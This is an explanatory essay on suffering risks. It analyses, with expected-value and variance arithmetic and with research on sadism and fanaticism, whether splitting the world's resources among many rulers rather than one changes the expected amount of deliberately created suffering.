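# Whether splitting resources among many actors lowers expected deliberately created suffering

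## The two kinds of world being compared

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Dedicated research on them began only around 2015, and much of it appears on the websites of small research organisations and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of this literature deals with people, groups and states that would make others suffer on purpose if they had the means. It raises the question of whether we should expect less deliberate suffering when one ruler holds all the power or when many rulers each hold a little.

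The two worlds in this example have the same total resources, divided into a hundred equal parcels. Any given ruler has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being cruel, meaning that the ruler would spend resources on making others suffer if free to do so. In one world, a single ruler holds all hundred parcels. Most likely that ruler is not cruel and nobody suffers by design, but a cruel ruler could use every parcel to cause suffering. In the other world, a hundred rulers hold one parcel each. At least one of them is probably cruel, so some deliberate suffering is likely, but each cruel ruler controls only one parcel.

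A natural measure is expected suffering, which is the sum of the suffering in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. In hypothetical units, a plan with a 10 percent chance of 50 units of suffering and a 90 percent chance of 2 units has an expected suffering of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 units. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni bases his case for working on s-risks on this quantity. One of his premises is that reducing expected intense suffering should be among the top priorities of anyone trying to influence the long-term future. He adds that the most effective way to reduce it is to try to prevent the worst plausible outcomes. This claim is about where effort is most effective, and it gives the worst outcomes no extra weight beyond their size and probability.

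### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The single ruler of the hundred parcels is only one kind of singleton. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton also doesn't have to run everything from the centre. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, where an enormous variety of people pursue their own ends, and he imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed.

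A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. But if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would treat them as one agency, and hence as a singleton, even without a common government. A world divided into many states therefore doesn't necessarily contain many independent powers.

A multipolar world is one in which several independent powers each control part of the resources and none stands above the rest. Today's world is multipolar, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues, 2026) notes that the world has been so for essentially all of history. Even just after the Cold War, the United States never controlled the whole world, and North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty throughout. The paper also cites a Metaculus forecast that gives a 74 percent chance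 of a multipolar outcome from transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power). Bostrom, pointing to the progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a long multipolar period could come before a singleton.

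Either arrangement might last. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable. Althaus and colleagues think a multipolar world could also persist indefinitely, if defence becomes much easier than attack and if advanced AI lets each regime crush opposition at home. DiGiovanni calls conditions like these "persistent states", meaning that once entered, they last for a very long time or for ever. They are a large part of why the comparison interests people, because a bad ruler might stay in power permanently instead of dying after a few decades.

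### Suffering that somebody wants

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts risks of vast suffering (s-risks) by mechanism. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of something else that an agent wants. His example of the mechanism is factory farming, where miserable conditions happen to be the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. A future version might be a huge number of simulations, run for research or entertainment, containing minds that can suffer. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. In an agential s-risk, an agent wants to cause harm, and Baumann lists sadism, hatred between groups and the desire for revenge as motives.

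For Baumann, an s-risk must involve suffering that exceeds all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming falls short of this, although by DiGiovanni's figures it killed about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. A cruel dictator of one present-day country would fall far short too, but we can still compare one ruler with many at that smaller scale.

Deliberate suffering is suffering that an actor creates because it wants the suffering, whether for pleasure, out of hatred or as punishment. This is slightly narrower than Baumann's agential category, which also includes threats. A power that threatens to torture prisoners unless its rival gives way may not want to torture anyone. If it carries out the threat, the torture is intentional, but the power wanted leverage rather than suffering.

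Counting only deliberate suffering leaves out a lot of other suffering, which could change which of the two worlds is preferable. Bostrom, for example, argues that a singleton could prevent arms races and ruinous evolutionary competition, both of which could do great harm that nobody wanted.

How much future suffering would be deliberate is disputed. Baumann lists the relative size of the categories as an open research question, while Althaus and colleagues argue that intentional harm will plausibly come to dominate. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen sharply since 1800 as technology improved, and a civilisation with near-total control over its surroundings would get more or less the outcomes its most powerful members wanted. This argument has some force, but the trend concerns human deaths. Industrial animal farming, which causes incidental harm, grew enormously over the last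 part of the same period with the help of the same technological progress. Better technology therefore doesn't obviously remove incidental harm that people are content to ignore, even if it removes the accidents they care about.

### Malevolent people and fanatics

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) begin by looking for personality traits that Hitler, Mao and Stalin shared. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler ordered a film of the slow hanging of the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved it and had it shown repeatedly.

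To describe the pattern, Althaus and Baumann use the Dark Tetrad, a set of four overlapping traits from personality psychology. Machiavellianism is manipulation and deceit in one's own interest, with indifference to morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong desire for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in inflicting pain. Althaus and Baumann treat these traits as matters of degree. Many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a small mishap, but few would enjoy watching torture. They reserve the word "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated traits. They admit that judgments about the personalities of dead people are uncertain, and that historians may be quicker to find dark traits in leaders who did great harm.

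A malevolent person in this sense isn't necessarily a cruel actor, since only one of the four traits is enjoying other people's pain. A ruler who scored high on the other three might kill millions to hold on to power, then lose interest in hurting anyone once power was secure.

Ideological fanatics have a different motive for cruelty. Althaus and colleagues define them by a "fanatical triad": absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but they usually have in mind a few serious criminals and a limited punishment. The division is dangerous because a fanatic may think that everyone who rejects the ideology is a wrongdoer, and that no torment is too long or too intense. In an earlier forum post, Althaus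 contrasted sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good.

Malevolent people are also mostly self-centred, whereas many fanatics will die for their cause. The serial killer Ted Bundy had no real ideology, while many followers of murderous movements were ordinary people who were looking for meaning and certainty or going along with the group. The two types tend to overlap in the leaders of fanatical movements, who have almost always had strongly elevated dark traits as well.

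Some survey evidence suggests that both types lean towards the same wish. Althaus and colleagues asked people in six countries whether, if hell doesn't exist, humanity should create one where evil people would suffer for ever. A worrying minority consistently agreed. Agreement correlated at 0.25 with a standard measure of sadism and at between 0.26 and 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism. These correlations are modest and, as Althaus and colleagues stress, come from online samples answering an abstract hypothetical. Nobody knows how many of the respondents would help to create such a place.

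### Sadism and spite

Psychologists usually define sadism by enjoyment. Foulkes (2019), in the review article *Sadism*, describes it as a trait marked by enjoyment of other people's pain or suffering, and notes that researchers still disagree about what exactly it is. That definition includes a torturer who enjoys inflicting pain, but not a righteous punisher who takes no pleasure in it. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, covers both by defining sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some contexts. "Intrinsic" means that the person wants the suffering for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. Under this definition, someone who longs for an enemy to suffer, tries to bring it about, and finds the result fair is sadistic even if they don't enjoy it.

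The definition is also stricter than everyday usage because it excludes behaviour that only looks sadistic. A spectator at a bullfight may enjoy the skill and danger without caring about the bull. A cat that plays with an injured bird probably doesn't know that the bird is suffering. Buhler criticises some psychological questionnaires on the same grounds, because agreeing that fist-fights are exciting to watch is weak evidence that a person wants anybody to be hurt. His clearer examples of sadism include internet users who send flashing images to people with epilepsy, hoping to cause a seizure.

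This strictness matters in practice. A ruler who causes pain as a means to an end would stop if an easier means came along, and an indifferent ruler might accept a painless alternative that was no harder to carry out. Neither change would satisfy a ruler who wants the pain itself.

Spite is close to sadism and often confused with it. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025), Buhler takes his definition of spite from Nicolas Macé and colleagues, who call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. A purely spiteful agent could be satisfied with wrecking a victim's plans even if the victim never found out, but a sadist would not be, because a sadist cares about what the victim feels. Buhler calls the overlap spiteful sadism, as when someone makes a show of eating meat because it upsets a vegetarian, and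 he suspects that most human behaviour that looks spiteful is of this mixed kind. He also thinks spite may sometimes be worth having, since an agent known to hit back is harder to bully. A purely spiteful ruler would be dangerous to neighbours but would not be a cruel actor, because that ruler would not be seeking the suffering of others.

### Fear of one ruler and fear of many

Writers on s-risks have worried about both worlds. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient artificial general intelligence and with mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer), which would let the dictator live forever. Such a ruler might come to control the Earth and eventually the observable universe, with nobody left to keep any sadistic tendencies in check. Bostrom adds, more generally, that states can turn bad too, but when a singleton does, a whole civilisation turns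 bad with it.

People who fear a world of many rulers point out that dividing resources guarantees nothing about who will control each share. Althaus and colleagues count three authoritarian states with clearly fanatical governments today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its output. Those small shares are reassuring now, but Althaus and colleagues doubt that small shares would be reassuring in a civilisation spread across space, where fanatics with a permanent hold on just 1 percent of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. Buhler notes that more agents with lasting control over the future may mean more potential for conflict, and DiGiovanni adds that the distances between space settlements could make it very hard for them to act together against an s-risk. Such concerns lead some people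 to prefer a less multipolar future.

Althaus co-wrote both the warning about the permanent dictator and the warning about the permanent fanatical enclave. The two warnings are compatible, since either outcome could be a catastrophe. Which is worse in expectation depends on how likely each one is and on how much more suffering a cruel actor would create with all resources than with a small share.

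## Why dividing resources can leave expected suffering unchanged

The simplest assumption is that a cruel ruler creates suffering in proportion to their resources, so one with twice the resources deliberately creates twice as much suffering. If that is right, and three other conditions hold, dividing the world among many rulers does not change expected suffering.

In an invented example, total resources are 100 units, and a cruel actor creates one unit of suffering with each unit of resources it holds. If a single ruler holds everything and has a 1-in-20 chance of being cruel, expected suffering is 1/20 × 100 = 5. If the same resources are split equally among 20 powers, and exactly one of them is certain to be cruel, that power holds 5 units and expected suffering is 1 × 5 = 5. Expected suffering stays the same because the chance that some actor is cruel is 20 times higher, but the cruel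 actor controls a twentieth as much.

The same arithmetic applies to the permanent fanatical enclave. If harm is proportional to resources, expected suffering is the same whether fanatics are sure to keep 1 percent of the accessible universe or have a 1 percent chance of holding all of it. Anyone who thinks the chance of fanatical world domination is above 1 percent should therefore expect more suffering from it than from the enclave. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism is less likely to dominate the world than to die out, but they don't put a number on either.

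### The same answer for any number of powers

It is artificial to suppose that exactly one power in 20 is cruel. More realistically, each power has some chance of being cruel and nobody knows in advance how many will be. Suppose each of the 20 has a 5 percent chance, independently of the others. The possible outcomes are then:

| Cruel powers | Probability | Suffering | Probability × suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
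| 0 | 35.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 5 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 15 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 20 | 0.27 |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 25 or more | 0.07 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to 5 again. Outcomes with several cruel powers make up for the outcomes with none.

There is a quicker way to get this answer, and it works for any number of powers. Call the number of powers n and the probability that any given power is cruel p. Each power holds R/n, and if it is cruel it creates k × R/n of suffering. Its contribution to expected suffering is therefore p × k × R/n. There are n powers, so the total is n × p × k × R/n. The two n's cancel, leaving

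expected suffering = kpR.

With k = 1, p = 0.05 and R = 100, this is 5 for one power, for 20 powers and for a million.

### Why the powers needn't be independent or equal

The quick method adds up each power's average contribution to suffering and ignores any connection between the powers. This gives the correct expected total even if cruelty tends to appear in many powers at once, because that correlation doesn't change the sum of the averages.

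Dividing resources among many actors can leave expected suffering unchanged because of linearity of expectation, the theorem that the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the parts' expected values. Zhao points out in *Linearity of expectations* that the parts need not be independent, and Meyer (2013) proves the theorem in *Linearity of Expectation* by rearranging terms. We can therefore add up the probability-weighted suffering outcome by outcome or actor by actor and get the same total, just as we can total a table of figures by rows or by columns.

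A world of two powers shows this with small numbers. Each holds 50 units and has a 5 percent chance of being cruel.

- If they are independent, there is a 9.5 percent chance that exactly one is cruel and a 0.25 percent chance that both are. Expected suffering is 0.095 × 50 + 0.0025 × 100 = 5.
- If they are always alike, there is a 5 percent chance that both are cruel. Expected suffering is 0.05 × 100 = 5.
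- If they are never cruel together, there is a 10 percent chance that exactly one is. Expected suffering is 0.10 × 50 = 5.

Zhao gives the example of shuffling n numbered cards and counting how many land in their original positions. Each card has a 1-in-n chance, so the expected count is n × 1/n = 1 for any number of cards. This holds even though the cards aren't independent, since if all but one are in their original positions, the last must be too.

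The shares don't have to be equal either, because the theorem allows any fixed weights. If three powers hold 60, 30 and 10 units and each has a 5 percent chance of being cruel, their contributions are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, which again add up to 5. So a world with one superpower and many small states has the same expected suffering as a world of equals, as long as the superpower and the small states are equally likely to be cruel.

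### What division does change

The average stays the same, but the spread of outcomes around it can shrink a lot. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance between the outcome and its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the suffering.

With a single ruler, suffering is kR with probability p and zero otherwise. The average of its square is pk²R², and subtracting the square of its average, p²k²R², leaves a variance of k²R²p(1−p). With n equal powers, each holds one nth of the resources, so the variance of its contribution is n² times smaller. Variances of independent quantities add up, and there are n of them, so

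variance = k²R²p(1−p)/n.

In the running example, the variance is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475 for a single ruler, which gives a standard deviation of about 21.8. For 20 independent powers it is 475/20 = 23.75, and the standard deviation is about 4.9.

The same formula appears in finance. Wharton's *Portfolio Variance with Many Risky Assets* shows that splitting money equally among N uncorrelated and equally risky assets divides the variance by N. Suppose an investor can put $100 into one company that has a 5 percent chance of going bust, or $5 into each of 20 such companies. The expected loss is $5 in both cases. With one company the investor loses everything or nothing, while with 20 independent companies the investor typically loses a few dollars. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, observed that investors who look only at the expected return have no reason to prefer one split to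 another when all the assets offer the same return. He thought this was a good reason to reject the rule, since spreading investments is plainly sensible. Lower variance may or may not be valuable when the outcome is suffering, but the expected amount is the same either way.

Connections between the powers, which made no difference to the average, make a large difference to the spread. Let ρ be the correlation between any two powers' cruelty. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when either all of them are cruel or none is. Each pair of powers now adds a shared component to the variance, which becomes

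variance = k²R²p(1−p) × [1/n + (1−1/n)ρ].

MIT Sloan's *Diversification* gives a formula of the same form for an equally divided portfolio: 1/N times the average variance plus (N−1)/N times the average covariance (a measure of how far two returns move together). As N grows, only the covariance is left. For cruel powers with p = 0.05, kR = 100 and expected suffering of 5 throughout, the standard deviations are:

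| Number of powers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 13.9 | 21.8 |

With a correlation of 0.4, most of the reduction comes from the first few divisions, and the standard deviation cannot fall below about 13.8 however many powers there are. Similarly, in MIT Sloan's worked example, the average share has a monthly standard deviation of 10 percent and the average correlation is 0.4, so even a very large portfolio has a standard deviation of about 6.3 percent.

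The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how much the risk has been spread. Markowitz pointed out that sixty railway securities are less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly together. Twenty states whose rulers all belong to one ideological movement would be poorly diversified for the same reason. If ρ is 1, the 20 powers have the same spread of outcomes as a single ruler. Bostrom similarly suggests that advanced cultures with fundamentally the same values should count as one singleton.

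The formula also covers the opening example, in which exactly one of the 20 powers was cruel. If any of them could be the cruel one, learning that one power is cruel rules out all the others, so their correlation is negative, at −1/19. Substituting this into the brackets gives a variance of zero, which is correct because suffering is 5 units whichever power is cruel.

### The four assumptions

This equality depends on each power contributing p × k × R/n to expected suffering, with p and k staying the same however the resources are divided. That requires four assumptions. If any of them fails, dividing resources may raise or lower expected suffering, depending on how the assumption fails.

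Dividing resources leaves expected suffering unchanged only if harm is proportional to resources. Otherwise, the harm each cruel ruler does is some other function, f(R/n), instead of k × R/n, and expected suffering becomes n × p × f(R/n). This equals the single ruler's p × f(R) only if a ruler with all the resources does exactly n times as much harm as a ruler with 1/n of them. Suppose a cruel ruler of the whole world would create 100 units of suffering, but a cruel ruler of a twentieth of it would create only 2, rather than the proportional 5. Dividing the world would then cut expected suffering from 5 to 2. If the smaller ruler would create 8, dividing would raise it to 8. "Resources" also has to mean whatever harm is proportional to. The share of the world's people under today's three clearly fanatical governments is about four times those governments' share of its output, so the choice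 between these measures matters.

The chance of cruelty, p, has to be the same at every n, so a sole ruler of the world must be as likely to be cruel as any one ruler among 20. If the sole ruler's chance were 10 percent and each of the 20 had a 5 percent chance, dividing the world would cut expected suffering from 10 to 5. Markowitz similarly had to assume that the returns investors anticipate don't depend on how they divide their money. That assumption is usually safe for a small investor, whose purchases hardly affect how a company is run. It is much less safe for political power, because how the world comes to have one ruler or 20 affects who the rulers are.

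For division to leave expected suffering unchanged, cruelty must be unrelated to the size of a power's share within the divided world. Shares can be unequal, and so can the chances of cruelty, as long as the larger shares don't go systematically to the crueller or the kinder powers. Suppose two powers hold 90 and 10 units and their average chance of cruelty is 5 percent. If the large one has a 9 percent chance and the small one a 1 percent chance, expected suffering is 8.1 + 0.1 = 8.2. With the chances swapped, it is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. When the powers are still fighting over their shares, the shares are also uncertain, and linearity doesn't justify multiplying an average share by an average chance of cruelty. As Zhao notes, the expected value of a product generally differs from the product of the expected values unless the two quantities are uncorrelated. Each ruler's character must therefore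 be unrelated to how much that ruler holds, although, as described earlier, different rulers' characters don't have to be independent of each other.

Finally, the calculation assumes that no power affects another's conduct and that each cruel power uses its whole share to create suffering. If the neighbours of the one cruel power among 20 pressed it to halve its cruelty, suffering would fall from 5 to 2.5. If it conquered one of those neighbours, it would hold 10 units and suffering would rise to 10. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. Such a deal changes what each power does with its share, so kpR no longer gives the right total.

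### Forethought on dividing the future

The nearest published reasoning is in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. In it, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the idea that people who care about the long-term future should work only on preventing existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent ruin. That idea would make sense if nearly every possible future were either superb or worth almost nothing.

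One of MacAskill and Assadi's main objections is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. The groups might split space into territories roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Even if one use of resources were vastly better than all others, only some groups might choose it. The future could then have anywhere from about 0 to 100 percent of its possible value, depending on how much those groups controlled. MacAskill and Assadi also apply this to harm. If there is a limit to how good outcomes can be but not to how bad, a divided civilisation could be anywhere from "somewhat good" to "almost maximally bad", depending on the fraction of its resources that goes into producing bad things.

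The cruel powers' fraction of resources plays the same role in kpR. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the shares are worth influencing, since even a slightly larger share for people with better values would slightly improve the expected future. They don't ask whether the number of groups matters when the chance of cruelty is held fixed.

They offer some support for treating harm as proportional. They imagine a solar system devoted to huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either make this hell ten times as large or painlessly end civilisation before the hell began. They find it fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, in which case using the technology would be right only if the chance of the larger hell were below one in ten. This intuition is about how bad a given amount of suffering is, not about whether a ruler with ten times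 the resources would create ten times as much.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* comes closer to this result, though for good actors instead of cruel ones. In its main model, an auction distributes the resources of space after a period of very rapid AI progress. Most powerholders are "easygoers", who want the Milky Way and nearby galaxies and care little about the rest. A few are "bodhisattvas", who would fill distant space with flourishing beings, and a few are "rivals", who want it for something incompatible. The bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant resources according to their numbers. Once there are enough powerholders that at least one is likely to be a bodhisattva or rival, adding more powerholders reduces the variance but leaves the expected value unchanged.

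With fewer powerholders, however, adding more raises the expected value. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. A single randomly chosen ruler has a 1-in-10,000 chance of putting distant space to good use. With millions of powerholders, bodhisattvas can expect about half of it, because the easygoers leave it to whoever wants it.

If we replace the bodhisattvas in this model with cruel actors, dividing resources could increase expected suffering. Each cruel actor would no longer be limited to 1/n of the resources, because they could also take whatever the others left unclaimed. Going from one ruler to millions would raise the expected share of distant space held by cruel actors from 1 in 10,000 to about half. Dividing resources therefore leaves expected suffering unchanged only if the other actors keep their full shares, including the parts they have no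 use for.

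## How suffering grows with a cruel actor's resources

One ruler and many came out equal because a cruel ruler with twice the resources did twice the harm. Real tyrants may not behave like that. A tyrant with a small country might need most of its income just to stay in power, while a tyrant with a continent might run out of people to hate. A simple way to cover both possibilities is to make harm proportional to resources raised to some power a, the scaling exponent:

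harm = k × (resources)^a.

Suppose the harm a ruler does is proportional to the ruler's resources raised to the power a. If a is 1, doubling the resources doubles the harm. If a is 2, doubling the resources quadruples the harm, and returns are convex, meaning the curve of harm against resources bends upwards. If a is 0.5, a ruler needs four times the resources to do twice the harm, and returns are concave.

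A single ruler's expected harm is p × k × R^a. When n equal powers divide the resources, each cruel one does k × (R/n)^a of harm, and there are n powers that might be cruel, so the total is

n × p × k × (R/n)^a = p × k × R^a × n^(1−a).

Dividing the world therefore multiplies expected harm by n^(1−a):

| Scaling exponent (a) | 2 powers | 20 powers | 100 powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 10 |
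| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Dividing resources among 20 powers cuts expected harm to a twentieth if the exponent a is 2 and multiplies it by about 4.5 if a is 0.5. When a is close to 1, division changes expected harm much less if there are few powers, but with a million powers, even an exponent of 0.9 would make expected harm four times as large.

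### Jensen's inequality

The direction of the effect follows from Jensen's inequality and doesn't depend on this particular formula. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its heights at several points is at least as great as its height at the average of those points. The inequality is reversed if the curve bends downwards.

Suppose a cruel person either holds 5 units of resources for certain or has a 1-in-20 chance of holding 100 units and otherwise holds nothing. Either way, the average holding is 5 units. If harm is convex in resources, the gamble does more harm on average, because a person with 100 units does more than 20 times the harm of a person with 5. If harm is concave, the certain 5 units do more. The gamble corresponds to a singleton that has a 1-in-20 chance of being cruel, and the certain 5 units correspond to a world of 20 equal powers in which one is cruel.

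This works as long as an actor with no resources does no harm and the curve bends the same way over the whole range. Real curves might bend upwards in one place and downwards in another, and then it helps to rewrite expected suffering as

p × R × (harm per unit of resources by a cruel actor holding R/n).

The first part, p × R, is the expected amount of resources that cruel actors hold, and it is the same for any n. So the comparison between one ruler and 20 depends on whether a cruel actor does more harm *per unit of resources* when it holds everything or when it holds a twentieth.

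### Thresholds and satiation

In the running example, R is 100, n is 20 and p is 0.05. Suppose every ruler must spend the first 2 units on survival or defence, and a cruel one spends the rest on suffering. A cruel singleton has 98 units left, so expected harm is 0.05 × 98 = 4.9. Each of the 20 powers has 3 units left, so expected harm is 20 × 0.05 × 3 = 3. Division helps here because the 20 powers together spend 40 units on survival or defence, while a singleton spends only 2. With 50 powers, each would spend its whole share this way, and a cruel one would have nothing left to spend on suffering.

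If survival takes no resources and a cruel actor wants to use only 5 units to cause suffering, a cruel singleton uses the other 95 on something else. Expected harm is then 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. In the divided world, each power holds exactly 5 units and a cruel one uses them all to cause suffering, so expected harm is 20 times as high, at 20 × 0.05 × 5 = 5.

Both effects could operate at once. If a ruler needs 2 units to survive and a cruel one loses interest after creating 40 units of suffering, expected harm is:

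| Number of powers | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0 |

The worst number of powers is three, because each cruel power would be rich enough to do harm but not quite rich enough to be satisfied. A cruel singleton would leave most of the world alone, and 50 cruel powers would each be too poor to do harm. So even if we knew for certain that cruelty had both a threshold and a limit, we couldn't conclude that more division is always better or always worse.

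### Why harm might grow faster than resources

Fixed costs are the most obvious reason for suffering to grow faster than a cruel actor's resources. A regime needs police, guards and a way to deter invasion before it can do whatever it likes to its subjects. These costs can be large. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that North Korea spends around 25 percent of its output on its military and nuclear programme, even though many of its people are malnourished. Many European countries have often spent less than 2 percent on defence.

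North Korea also shows that a state needs few resources to act with impunity. Its output is about $30 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of America's, yet according to Althaus and colleagues it gets away with human rights abuses partly because it can credibly threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. If a thousandth of the American economy is enough, then a cruel power with a twentieth of the world's resources is far above the threshold, and the fixed spending needed to deter intervention would barely reduce the harm it could do.

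However, some security spending rises with the strength of a power's neighbours. If 20 powers each spent a quarter of their holdings on defence against one another, a cruel one would have 3.75 of its 5 units left, and expected harm would be 3.75. If a singleton spent only 2 percent on keeping order, expected harm would be 4.9. The difference comes from having rivals rather than from being small, since a lone power with 5 units wouldn't need to spend on defence.

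Technology can be a fixed cost too. A ruler who wanted to create artificial minds to torment them would first have to develop the technology, and a small power might never manage that alone. But Althaus and colleagues point out that fanatical regimes have often kept up by stealing technology from more open societies, and they worry that such regimes could steal the trained weights of advanced AI models in the same way. Stealing technology takes far fewer resources than developing it, which lowers the threshold again.

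Another reason for convexity is that a more powerful ruler has less to fear from others. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) argues that churches, unions, newspapers, parties and officials with divided loyalties all make it hard for a government to organise a massacre, and that killing rises steeply where these restraints are missing. If rival states restrain a ruler in a similar way, harm could jump when a ruler goes from controlling 95 percent of the world to controlling all of it, because no rivals would remain.

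This extrapolates from Rummel's evidence, because he measured how freely governments could act inside their own borders. A government's power at home can be absolute in a tiny state and weak in a huge one. Rummel also observes in *20th Century Democide* that most mass murder by governments happens under cover of war, revolution or guerrilla war, or in their aftermath. A singleton would have no foreign wars to provide that cover, though it could still have revolts.

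### Why harm might level off

A cruel ruler's appetite for cruelty may have limits. Someone who enjoys watching torture has limited time to watch it, and may get no more pleasure from a ten-thousandth victim. Even without such a limit, people's feelings respond weakly to large numbers. A ruler who hates a group may get about as much satisfaction from hurting a million of its members as from hurting ten million, and so may not use the extra resources needed to hurt ten million.

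Harm also depends on whether the ruler wants to hurt a fixed number of people or a fixed fraction of them. A ruler who wants revenge on 500 personal enemies has no more victims after annexing another continent. If the ruler believes that a fixed fraction of people deserve to suffer, though, the number of victims grows in proportion to the number of subjects. The survey by Althaus and colleagues suggests that many people do think in fractions, at least when prompted to. Among the 1,084 participants whose answers met the inclusion criteria, more than half said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent. A ruler of the whole world who acted on the belief that 1 percent deserve this would have about 80 million victims, while a ruler of a twentieth of the world's population would have about 4 million.

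The list of enemies may also keep growing, so that there is always somebody left to punish. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment, demand ever crueller punishments and keep widening the definition of an enemy. They give the Reign of Terror in the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution as examples.

Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics are harder to satisfy than other people. Most of us settle for what is convenient, and a selfish person would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two. Moral ambitions have no such natural limit, and the paper quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that fanaticism "is never glutted". Its examples of large-scale ambition are Hitler's thousand-year Reich, the global caliphate that Osama bin Laden and ISIS wanted, and the communist vision of world revolution. These examples are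 only partly relevant because they are ambitions to rule or convert people, and a movement could want the whole world without wanting suffering in proportion to it.

Althaus and colleagues expect that advanced AI could let fanatics inflict extreme suffering with relatively few resources. This would also push towards concavity, but only if something other than resources limited the harm, such as a ruler's appetite for it or the number of people within reach. A ruler who can already do all the harm they want won't do more with extra resources. But if harming each victim takes a tenth as many resources as before, a ruler who wants as many victims as possible will harm ten times as many and still be short of resources.

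### Wants that fill up and wants that don't

How much a very rich ruler spends on cruelty also depends on the ruler's other wants. Economists have a simple model of this, quasilinear preferences, which MacAskill and Assadi use in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. A person's total satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on things like food and comfort, which give less and less extra satisfaction, and y is spending on something that never loses its appeal. A poor person spends mostly on x. As wealth grows, another dollar of comfort becomes worth less and less, until the person puts every extra dollar into y.

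MacAskill and Assadi discuss this model because it seems to offer hope that very rich people will devote most of their wealth to doing good. They are not convinced, because the insatiable desire could just as well be to live as long as possible or to build endless temples to a favoured god. It could also be a desire to be cruel.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* has a numerical example that is easy to adapt. In it, a person who spends x dollars on basic goods gets √x units of satisfaction, and each dollar spent on simulations of themselves adds another 0.025 units, without limit. An extra dollar of basic goods adds about 1/(2√x) units, which is more than 0.025 until x reaches 400. Everyone therefore spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations. A dictator who owned all the world's wealth, $100 trillion, would spend practically all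 of it on simulations. If 10 billion people instead owned $10,000 each, they would together spend $4 trillion on basic goods and $96 trillion on simulations.

If we replace the simulations with suffering, the $400 works like the 2 units for survival in the threshold case. Dividing the world among 10 billion owners, each as likely to be cruel as the dictator, would reduce expected harm by only 4 percent. If everybody were a hundred times richer, it would reduce it by 0.04 percent. Harm becomes almost exactly proportional to resources once each share is large compared with what its owner needs for other things, provided each extra dollar buys as much suffering as the last. That is plausible if the dictator can create new victims, but much less plausible if the only possible victims are existing people.

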